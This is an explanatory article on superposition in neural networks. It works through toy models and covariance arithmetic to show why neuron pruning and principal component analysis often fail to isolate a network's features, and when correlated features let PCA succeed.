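# Why superposition undermines neuron pruning and principal components as ways to find a network's features

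## Features, neurons and principal components: what each method assumes

In superposition, a neural network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. Such an explanation must start by dividing the network into parts small enough to study one at a time, a step that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call decomposition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The next steps are to describe the parts and test the descriptions.

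Two of the oldest ways to divide a network into parts are neuron pruning, which deletes the units that seem to matter least, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the network's activity varies most. Neither came out of research on superposition. Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026). Whether either method finds anything meaningful depends on how the network arranges its features.

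### Activation vectors and feature directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a layer that produces 512 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). We can treat those 512 numbers as an arrow in 512-dimensional space, which lets us talk about directions, lengths and angles.

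A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It helps to use "feature" only for what researchers are looking for, not for what a method returns, because the dispute is about whether the two are the same.

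Most work on superposition starts from a linear picture of how features enter the activations:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the activation vector, which has m entries, and f lists the values of the d features, with zero for absent features. Each column wᵢ of the matrix W is a feature direction, the vector that feature i adds to the activations when it is present. If a text is in Arabic and mentions a dog, h contains the Arabic direction plus the dog direction, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear, and computing a feature's value, such as whether a text is in Arabic, may be complicated.

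Treating each feature as a single direction is an approximation. Researchers can detect many features along single directions, and can change a model's behaviour by adding such a direction to its activations, but Barez and colleagues list counterexamples. For instance, work reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that days of the week lie on a circle in two dimensions.

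Suppose that every feature direction has length 1. The simplest way to read feature i back out of h is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ, which gives

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ), summing over all j other than i.

The sum on the right is interference, the error that other features cause in one feature's reading when their directions overlap with its own. It is zero if all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles). It is also zero when the overlapping features are absent, so interference depends heavily on how often features are present. A feature is sparse if it is absent on most inputs, as "this text is in Arabic" would be in a mostly English collection.

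### Neurons and the residual stream

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token separately, and in the standard design such a block takes the residual-stream vector x and adds

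W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

to the stream, where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on every coordinate by itself. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector just after σ.

The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. If we multiply everything that enters the stream by an invertible matrix M, and apply M⁻¹ wherever a layer reads from it, the network computes the same outputs (ignoring normalisation steps), although every coordinate now holds a different number. This matters for pruning because we have no reason to expect a feature to lie along coordinate 17, say, rather than along a direction that combines several coordinates. The same change of basis fails inside an MLP block, because rotating a vector before σ gives a different result from rotating it afterwards.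 Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out its axes and makes features somewhat more likely to align with them.

A single neuron sometimes tracks a feature closely, but the network may barely depend on that neuron. In 2023 experiments summarised by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons in the Pythia family of language models that detect French text. They then tried ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero or its average to see what changes. Ablating one French-text neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

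Neurons often don't match features cleanly. One of the 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they don't prove that it is present. Suppose a layer has two neurons that can take negative as well as positive values, and two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are still orthogonal, and there are only two features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue for defining superposition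 by the feature directions rather than by what the neurons respond to.

Bricken and colleagues give a different reason why neurons become polysemantic. Their example has a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read features off neurons, whatever the cause, but finding such neurons does not show what caused them.

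### Room for more features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions. If a network has more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

The overlaps can be small, though. The dot product of two directions in 512 dimensions is a sum of 512 products. If the directions are random, about half of the products are negative and they mostly cancel. The typical result is about 1/√512, or 0.044, which puts the two directions within three degrees of a right angle. In two dimensions, there are only two products, and they often don't cancel. At most m directions can be exactly orthogonal in m dimensions, but the number that can fit with every pair nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with m, as Elhage and colleagues note, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

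Representing more features than a layer has dimensions causes interference. Suppose the 512-dimensional layer uses random feature directions and twenty features are present, each with value 1. Taking the dot product with an absent feature's direction then typically gives a false value of about 0.2. With five hundred features present, the false value is around 1, as large as a real feature would produce. Keeping interference low therefore requires few features to be present at once, as well as small overlaps between pairs. A nonlinearity with a threshold can also help by removing small false readings.

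The smallest example has two features in one dimension. Shi and colleagues give them opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, with each feature independently either present (1) or absent (0). h is positive when only feature 1 is present, negative when only feature 2 is present, and zero when both or neither are. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, both occur together on one input in ten thousand, and a ReLU readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the features are.

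The mathematics is more certain than the claim that large language models store their features this way. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks they trained on synthetic data. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons, the most visible evidence for it, have other possible explanations.

### What pruning must assume

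Neuron pruning scores every neuron, for example by the size of its weights or the rise in loss when it is ablated, and removes whole neurons, starting with the lowest scores. Removing an MLP neuron means deleting a row of W_in, an entry of b_in and a column of W_out. Researchers often then train the remaining network a little longer to recover the lost performance.

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps every neuron. Han and colleagues, in a 2015 paper that Sharkey and colleagues cite, removed weights of small magnitude and then continued training. This method doesn't identify any neurons as features, and a neuron that mixed two features can still mix them if a connection from each feature survives.

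Neuron pruning can find a network's features only if no two features share a neuron, though one feature may use several. Deleting the neurons of the unwanted features then leaves the wanted ones untouched. Engineers who prune a network only to make it smaller don't need this assumption, because it doesn't matter for their purpose what the remaining neurons represent.

In the earlier two-neuron layer, the feature directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the first neuron is deleted, each feature on its own produces 0.71 on the second, so the two cannot be told apart. Deleting the second neuron instead leaves 0.71 for one feature and −0.71 for the other, which cancel to zero when both are present. This layer has no superposition, so neuron pruning can go wrong simply because the features are at an angle to the neurons. Superposition makes this problem unavoidable for at least some features,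 because there are not enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### What PCA must assume

PCA chooses directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of their angle to the neurons. It subtracts the average from the activation vectors for many inputs, then finds the direction along which they vary most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to a total of m, the number of dimensions. To simplify the network's activations, one keeps the first few components and drops the rest. For any given number of components, this loses the least possible squared length from the centred activation vectors.

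The linear picture shows when the components will be features. Suppose that the features vary independently of one another, that feature i has variance vᵢ, and that all directions have length 1. The covariance matrix of the activations, whose eigenvectors are the principal components, is then

C = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂w₂w₂ᵀ + … + v_d w_d w_dᵀ.

Multiplying it by the direction of feature i gives

C wᵢ = vᵢwᵢ + Σ vⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ) wⱼ, summing over all j other than i.

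If the directions are orthogonal, the sum is zero and wᵢ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue vᵢ. If they overlap, the dot products in the sum, which also cause interference, generally make the principal components differ from the feature directions.

PCA can fail even when feature directions are orthogonal, if two features have equal variances. In the two-neuron layer, where neuron pruning failed, PCA finds both features exactly if one varies more than the other. If their variances are equal, the cloud of activations is equally wide in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. PCA therefore needs features that vary independently, have orthogonal directions and have distinct variances, and there can be no more features than dimensions.

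PCA returns at most m directions, and this limit on the number of features is the hardest to get around. Sharkey and colleagues give it as a key reason why researchers no longer regard methods like PCA as state of the art. In the one-dimensional example with h = f₁ − f₂, PCA can return only one axis, and both features lie on it.

PCA ranks components by variance, which also works against rare features. A feature that has value 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.25, while one that has value 1 on only 1% of inputs has a variance of about 0.01. Rare features therefore tend to end up among the components that researchers discard, yet rarity is what lets a network superpose features with little interference. *RAVEL* (2024), a test of interpretability methods on language models, notes another problem. PCA uses no labels, so there is no easy way to tell what information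 each component carries.

### Two projections

Deleting neurons and keeping the top principal components look like different operations, but for a given layer they have the same form. Both project the activation vector onto a smaller subspace. (PCA does this after subtracting the average, and an ablation that inserts averages also adds a constant, but neither changes the argument.) Write P for the projection. Then

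Ph = f₁Pw₁ + f₂Pw₂ + … + f_d Pw_d.

Neuron pruning chooses the subspace to keep by selecting neurons, and PCA chooses it by variance. Feature directions affect the choice only through the neurons' scores or the variance. A feature is fully preserved only if its direction lies inside the subspace, and fully removed only if its direction is perpendicular to the subspace. Part of any other feature remains, as a shorter vector.

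Projecting features onto fewer dimensions leaves their remnants less room. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the crowding. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, are at least d(d − m)/m. For a thousand features in 500 dimensions, this minimum is 1,000. If we project them onto 250 dimensions, every feature leaves a remnant, and we rescale the remnants to length 1, the minimum rises to 3,000. Discarding dimensions does not remove a matching share of the features unless those dimensions happen to hold whole features.

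Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions, usually more than there are dimensions, so that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Its most common form today is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that researchers train on another network's activations. Each hidden unit in the SAE, called a latent, gives one candidate feature direction.

Pruning and PCA fail to find features under superposition. Much of this follows from counting, because a layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons or principal components. Experiments are needed to show how badly the methods fail in a real network and whether a pruned network still performs its task.

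The other claim, that dictionary learning succeeds where neuron pruning and principal components fail, does not follow from counting features and dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is suitably tentative, arguing that if a network has more features than dimensions, a search for sparse combinations of directions *may* recover them. A larger dictionary provides enough candidates, but only experiments on the network can show whether they are the network's own features.

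## Five features in two dimensions: the toy model worked by hand

Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers cannot check directly whether a method has found them. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the features in advance. They generated random feature values, trained very small networks to compress those values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, and read the feature directions off the trained weights. With five features in two dimensions, we can calculate by hand what pruning and PCA do to each feature.

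### The model and its loss

Each input is a list f of d feature values. Any one value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. At S = 0.9, a feature is absent from nine inputs in ten. The values are independent of one another. The network turns them into m numbers and then tries to get the original list back:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

As before, the columns of W are the feature directions. Output i takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

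L = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)², summing over i.

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a number the researchers choose. It reflects the fact that missing some features hurts a real network's performance more than missing others. For instance, a floppy-ear detector is very useful in a classifier that must tell dog breeds apart.

The model applies no nonlinearity to the hidden vector h, so its entries are coordinates rather than neurons. For any rotation O of the hidden space, OW gives the same outputs as W, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Training therefore doesn't favor features that line up with the coordinate axes.

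### Why a linear network stops at m features

Without the ReLU, the output is WᵀWf + b and the whole network is linear. Elhage and colleagues found that this version always learns the m most important features, gives each one an orthogonal direction, and ignores the rest. This is PCA in another form. If each feature value is multiplied by √Iᵢ, the weighted loss becomes ordinary squared error, which the top m principal components minimise. For independent features of equal variance, those components are simply the m most important features. (The PCA here is on the feature list f, which only the experimenter has. Someone interpreting a real network can run PCA only on h.)

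A formula adapted from work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks shows why extra features don't pay:

L ∼ Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. Elhage and colleagues call the first term feature benefit. A feature that the network does not represent contributes its full importance to the loss, and this contribution shrinks to zero as the feature's direction grows to length 1. The second term is the loss from interference.

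This example has five features of importance 1 in two dimensions. If the network gives two of them perpendicular directions of length 1 and drops the other three, the loss is 3. If it instead gives all five features directions of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle, no feature is represented too weakly, but the interference adds up to 7.5. Shortening all five directions to a squared length of 0.4 brings the loss back down to 3, of which 1.8 comes from representing every feature too weakly and 1.2 from interference. No arrangement gets below 3, because WᵀW has at most two nonzero eigenvalues and the loss is its squared distance from the five-by-five identity matrix. So in a linear network with equal importances, superposition can at best match the loss from dropping features, and if the importances all differ, its loss is higher.

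### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU back in place, the loss is a weighted sum over inputs with no features present, one feature present, two present, and so on. When features are sparse, the first two cases dominate. An input with no features causes an error only if some bias is positive. For inputs with exactly one feature present, at value 1, the loss is

L₁ = Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

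with the second sum again over i ≠ j. The interference now sits inside a ReLU. If two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative, and the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. Negative interference is free as long as only one feature is present. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, though it also lowers the true reading.

For the five evenly spaced directions, with zero biases, the interference falls from 7.5 to about 0.95. Dropping three features still costs 3.

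Inputs with several features present are where the network pays for this arrangement, since a negative overlap can then cancel a true reading. In the earlier example of two on/off features in one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, the ReLU readout goes wrong only when both are present. If each occurs with probability p, this happens on a fraction p² of inputs. A feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the readout accounts for, known as R², is

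R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear R² stays at 1/2, because half of the variance of h comes from each feature whatever the value of p.

The same reasoning gives 2/5 for five evenly spaced features in two dimensions, and m/d in general for d directions spread evenly over m dimensions. Researchers often test for a named feature with a linear probe, a linear readout trained to detect it. Based on the two-feature case, Shi and colleagues warn that a low probe score need not mean the feature is missing from the layer.

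### When superposition appears

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, setting the importance of feature i to 0.7 to the power i. They measured the length of each feature's direction, which is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if not. They also projected all other feature directions onto that direction and summed the squares. This sum is 0 if the feature has a dimension to itself. When it reaches 1, the other features together can produce as strong a reading along that direction as the feature itself does.

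The linear network kept the five most important features, and so did the ReLU network when every feature was present on every input. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network began to represent more of them. It first arranged less important features in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions, and negative biases appeared. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed a similar pattern.

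Five features in two dimensions go through the same stages. When the features are always present, the network keeps two of them at right angles. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it keeps all five, in a pentagon. This is plausible because features occur together less often as sparsity rises. At 80% sparsity, 26% of inputs contain two or more of the five features, but at 90% only 8% do.

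The switch from one arrangement to another looked abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues tested this with two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the features' frequency from 100% down to 1%, training ten networks at each setting. The second feature was ignored, took up the whole dimension, or shared it with the first feature by pointing in the opposite direction. The borders between these outcomes were fairly sharp.

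On/off features give a simplified version of one border. Suppose that the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a smaller importance I. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average, the loss is I·p(1 − p). If it stores the two in opposite directions, the loss is (1 + I)p². Sharing the dimension is better when

p < I/(1 + 2I).

For equally important features, the threshold is one input in three, and for I = 0.1 it is one in twelve. The two losses cross at the threshold, so the best arrangement changes abruptly there while the loss changes continuously. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change.

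The calculation compares only arrangements picked in advance. Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the paper, allowed any weights and solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases. He found a regime that the original analysis had missed. When both features are common and important, the network can give them nearly the same weight, about 0.71 each, which leaves the two confused with each other. Superposition still replaces dropped features as sparsity rises, but he found that some of the transitions are gradual.

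### PCA on the pentagon

The five feature directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, with the first along axis 1. All five features have the same variance v. The last two columns of the table show what remains of each direction when one coordinate of h is deleted.

| Feature | Direction | After deleting coordinate 2 | After deleting coordinate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
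| 2 | (0.309, 0.951) | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 3 | (−0.809, 0.588) | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | (−0.809, −0.588) | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | (0.309, −0.951) | 0.309 | −0.951 |

The squares of the first coordinates add up to 2.5, as do the squares of the second, and the products of the two coordinates add up to zero. The covariance matrix of h is therefore 2.5v times the identity matrix, so h varies equally in every direction and no direction is a better first principal component than any other. On a finite sample, PCA would still return a first component, but sampling noise would determine its direction. Keeping both components doesn't help, because they only describe the same plane with new axes.

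Unequal variances help PCA only a little. If feature 1 has variance 2v and the others keep variance v, the variance of h is 3.5v along axis 1 and 2.5v along axis 2. The first principal component then points exactly along feature 1, so PCA finds that feature, but the other four features contribute 1.5v of the 3.5v in that direction. The second component must be perpendicular to the first, and no feature points that way.

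### Deleting a coordinate

Removing coordinate 2 makes features 2 and 5 indistinguishable from each other, and does the same to features 3 and 4. Feature 1 is also ambiguous. It gives a reading of 1 at full strength, but feature values in this model range from 0 to 1, and at a value of 0.309 it gives the same reading as feature 2 at full strength. A single coordinate can distinguish only two such features, one on each side of zero.

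Deleting coordinate 1 erases feature 1. Features 2 and 5 keep about 90% of their squared length, and features 3 and 4 keep about 35%. Deleting either coordinate removes half of the total squared length (2.5 out of 5), but it does not remove half of the features.

Which feature disappears is also arbitrary. Rotating the hidden space clockwise by 72 degrees leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but deleting coordinate 1 would then erase feature 2 instead of feature 1.

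### Reading the features with a threshold

All five features are recoverable from the intact vector h, provided that they occur one at a time. Suppose that feature 1 is present at value 1. The dot products of h with the five feature directions are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309.

Subtracting 0.309 from each reading, setting negative results to zero, and dividing by 0.691 turns the readings into 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. By symmetry, this works for any of the five features. The network can do the same with directions of length 1.20 and biases of −0.45. Elhage and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their trained pentagons, which have slightly negative biases and directions that lie off the unit circle to compensate.

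The threshold distorts weaker features. A feature present at 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and one below 0.309 comes out at zero. Training has to balance this loss against the false readings that the bias removes.

Two features at once can defeat the method entirely. If features 1 and 3 are both present at value 1, then

h = (1, 0) + (−0.809, 0.588) = (0.191, 0.588).

The dot products are now 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5 and −0.5. After thresholding and rescaling, only feature 2 is nonzero, at about 0.45, even though it is absent. The two features that are present both come out as zero.

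A cleverer readout would not fix this, because w₁ + w₃ equals 0.618 times w₂, so feature 2 alone, at a value of 0.618, produces the same h. If features are rare, feature 2 alone is a far more likely explanation than features 1 and 3 together, which makes it the sensible guess. A decoder could still separate the two cases if features were known to take only the values 0 and 1, because that would rule out a value of 0.618 for feature 2.

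The model handles neighbouring features better. When features 1 and 2 are both active, both appear in the output, although each has a value of 1.45 instead of 1. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, so both features appear for half of the pairs. The pentagon stores five features in two dimensions only for data in which two features are rarely active at once.

### Why variance cannot identify the directions

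The pentagon's symmetry makes PCA's failure look like bad luck, but the problem is general. For uncorrelated features of equal variance v, the covariance matrix of h is

C = vWWᵀ.

Let R be any orthogonal d-by-d matrix, and replace W by WR. Since RRᵀ is the identity,

(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

The covariance stays the same although the feature directions have changed. (Unlike the rotation O, which turns the whole hidden space, R mixes the features with one another.)

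A suitable R turns the pentagon into a layer with only two features, at right angles and each of length 1.58, while the other three have length zero. Both layers have covariance 2.5v times the identity, so variances and covariances alone cannot determine the features' directions, or even whether there are two features or five.

If the feature values were Gaussian, no other method could do better from the activations alone. Rotating independent Gaussian variables with equal variances leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so W and WR would produce the same distribution of activations. Sparse features are different because rotating a list of mostly zeros makes most of its entries nonzero.

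In the pentagon at 95% sparsity, about 77% of activation vectors are exactly zero and 20% come from a single feature, which puts them on one of five spokes. Only 2% come from several features at once. A plot of the vectors would show the spokes, but the covariance matrix doesn't, because the variance is the same in every direction. Dictionary learning uses the sparsity that the covariance matrix doesn't capture.

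PCA's second handicap is that it finds components one at a time, removing each direction from the activations before searching for the next. Without superposition, one could find features this way, but Elhage and colleagues note that the approach breaks down when feature directions overlap. Removing the direction of feature 1 from the pentagon also removes 10% of the squared length of features 2 and 5, and 65% of that of features 3 and 4. So even if PCA's first component is correct, removing it takes away part of the features still to be found.

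Sparsity makes it possible to recover the features but does not guarantee it. Cui and colleagues (2025), as cited by Shi and colleagues, analyzed sparse autoencoders in a simplified setting and found that the best autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

### Deleting neurons in a wide layer

With two coordinates, deleting one can erase one feature and barely affect another. In wide layers, deletions affect features more evenly. If feature directions are random, deleting a fraction q of the coordinates removes, on average, a fraction q of each feature's squared length. In a layer with 512 dimensions, deleting 128 coordinates removes 25% of a typical feature's squared length, give or take about three percentage points.

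So almost every feature survives in weakened form. The typical overlap between two surviving features rises from 0.044 to 0.051, because they share 384 dimensions instead of 512. A layer pruned this way is slightly noisier than the original and has about as many features left to explain.

This calculation treats neurons as random directions, which real neurons are not, so it overstates the problem if features partly line up with them. To study this, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, which turns its coordinates into neurons. They used ten features and five neurons, trained a thousand networks at each sparsity level, and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became sparser, neurons began to respond to several, and some networks contained neurons of both kinds. Neuron pruning could isolate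 a feature when features were common, and for some neurons in the mixed networks.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the network in this version of the model gains nothing from the ReLU in its hidden layer. If the neurons have biases, training makes these positive so that the neurons behave linearly. The researchers therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires the hidden ReLU. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the results were similar. Neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one feature, while many others had a large weight from one feature and small weights from several more.

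Neurons of this last kind can mislead a researcher who is choosing what to prune. Nearly all of their strongest activations come from the main feature, so they look more specific to that feature than they are. Deleting one to remove the main feature also removes part of the other features.

### A control without superposition

Two orthogonal features at an angle to the neurons, as in the earlier two-neuron layer, are a useful control because they involve no superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows such a pair next to two overlapping features, and in both drawings each neuron receives input from both features.

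Putting numbers on the orthogonal case shows that pruning and PCA need not fail together. Let feature 1 have direction (0.71, 0.71) and variance 4, and let feature 2 have direction (−0.71, 0.71) and variance 1. Adding up their contributions gives the covariance matrix

C = [2.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5],

with the semicolon separating its two rows. Each neuron has a variance of 2.5, just like each coordinate of the pentagon when v = 1. A pruning method that scored neurons by variance would have no reason to prefer either neuron, and deleting either one removes half of each feature's squared length and leaves both features on the same axis.

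PCA succeeds here. The first principal component is (0.71, 0.71), with variance 4, and the second is (−0.71, 0.71), with variance 1. Keeping only the first retains all of feature 1 and none of feature 2. The off-diagonal entries of this covariance matrix are both 1.5, and PCA uses them to determine how far to rotate the axes. In the pentagon's covariance matrix, those entries are zero.

If neuron pruning fails on a real network, the cause may be superposition or just a rotation. It would be evidence of a rotation if PCA succeeded, but both causes would remain possible if it failed, because PCA also fails when the variances are equal.

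Polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network that has enough neurons to give every feature its own. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and that training with a penalty that encourages sparse activations could preserve this overlap.

### How much depends on this particular model

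Elhage and colleagues found neat shapes in larger networks too. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies. This fraction is the squared length of the feature's direction divided by the sum of the squared projections of all feature directions, including its own, onto that direction. A feature in an antipodal pair gets 1/2 and one in a pentagon gets 2/5. The measured fractions clustered at these values and a few others, which correspond to triangles, tetrahedra and square antiprisms. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their model.

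Other toy models support that suspicion about the shapes, but they still produce superposition. Scherlis and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is its importance. The average loss is

(k − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

with the second sum over i ≠ j. Here k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A large k makes errors in representing features expensive compared with interference, so sharing dimensions becomes worthwhile.

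The threshold is a kurtosis of k = 3. At or below it, the best network gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing. Above it, the most important features still get whole dimensions and the least important get nothing, but those in between share dimensions. Gaussian variables also have a kurtosis of 3, and Gaussian features are the ones whose directions can't be recovered from activations. A feature that is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where it takes a positive or negative value of fixed size, has kurtosis 1/p, so it exceeds the threshold when p is below one third. The overlapping features form one large group, though, rather than the separate small polygons of the ReLU model.

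The polygons also become unnecessary at large sizes. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) analysed the ReLU model with very many equally important features and separate matrices for writing and reading. Each output then receives its own feature plus many small interferences, whose sum behaves like Gaussian noise. In a trained network with 512 features, each present on 4.5% of inputs, the weight from a feature to its own output was about 1.29 and the bias about −0.18, so the network amplifies and then subtracts, as the pentagon does. Cowsik and colleagues also constructed an artificial set of weights with the same overall statistics and reached the same loss as training did, which Indicates that at this scale only the total amount of overlap matters, not which features overlap.

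The advantage over linear networks also holds beyond two dimensions. In the setting Cowsik and colleagues studied, a linear network's loss falls only in proportion to its width, while the ReLU network's loss drops steeply once it has a few dimensions, if features are sparse. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved a related result for networks that use an odd power, such as the cube, in place of the ReLU. With m dimensions and features present with probability p, a linear network or one that keeps its features orthogonal can reduce the loss by order pm. With cubing and superposition, the reduction is of order pm³, provided that p is below about 1/m³ and there are more than m³ features. With ten dimensions, for example, each feature must be present on fewer than about one input in a thousand. The proof leaves out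 constant factors and establishes much less about more common features.

Changing the loss challenges the model more seriously than changing the nonlinearity. Suppose that each input contains one feature and that the loss counts only the error on that feature, ignoring false readings on the others. A linear network can then place a hundred directions of length 1 evenly around a circle and achieve a loss of zero, because each feature is read perfectly, even though its neighbours on the circle falsely read 0.998. The rule that linear networks don't use superposition therefore depends on the loss counting false readings.

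Whether real networks face such a loss depends on how later layers use the features. A later layer that only has to pick out the strongest reading can tolerate a lot of interference. False readings do damage when the layer needs roughly correct values for many features at once, and the balance between feature benefit and interference is then a better guide.

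## When a principal component is a feature: correlated features and contrast sets

The calculations so far used features that vary independently, but features of real text are often correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. Correlation helps PCA, because one direction can account for most of the variance of several features that tend to occur together.

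### Three correlated pairs

Elhage and colleagues trained their ReLU model on six features in two dimensions, grouped into three pairs. The two features of a pair, a and b, were always present or absent together. When present, each took its own random value between 0 and 1. The outcome depended on the density, the fraction of inputs on which a given pair is present.

| Density (approximate) | What the trained network did |
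|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Kept all six features, in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Merged one pair |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Merged two pairs |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Merged all three pairs |
| Above 0.5 | Came closest to PCA |

When the network merges a pair, it represents only the principal component (a + b)/√2 and ignores the other component, (a − b)/√2.

The arithmetic for a single pair explains why merging pays. If the pair is present with probability p, each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, and the covariance between the two is p/4 − p²/4. The variances of the two components are therefore

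(a + b)/√2: 7p/12 − p²/2

(a − b)/√2: p/12.

For rare pairs, the sum accounts for about seven eighths of the total variance. Suppose the network has one dimension for the pair. If it stores the sum and outputs half of a + b for each feature, the loss is p/12. If it stores a and drops b, the loss is about p/3 when p is small. Storing the features in opposite directions, which suits rare independent features, also gives a loss of p/3, because a and b are always present together and partly cancel.

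The network can do better than merging if other pairs are rarely present at the same time. A plane holds two numbers, which is enough to determine both a and b when no other pair is present. At a density of 0.05, at least one other pair accompanies a given pair about 10% of the time, and at 0.25 this rises to 44%. As these collisions become more common, it makes sense for the network to drop the differences first, since they have the least variance.

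Even if the network merges correlated pairs, PCA on the hidden activations may not find them. With all three pairs merged, the two-dimensional hidden space still contains three feature directions. If these are equally long and 120 degrees apart, the hidden vector varies equally in every direction, as it did for the pentagon, so any direction can serve as the first principal component.

### When overlap helps

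Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of model on features whose correlations came from real text instead of being invented. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding common function words. A feature was 1 if its word appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier toy models, the correct features are known.

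Interference can improve a reading when features are correlated. In an extreme case, two features always have the same value and share one dimension, each with weight 1/√2. The reading for feature 1 is f₁/2 + f₂/2, which equals f₁ because f₁ = f₂, so the interference term f₂/2 makes the reading correct. More generally, if the features' covariance matrix has rank m or less, the top m principal components reconstruct every feature exactly, however many features there are. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because a linear readout recovers the features even though their directions overlap.

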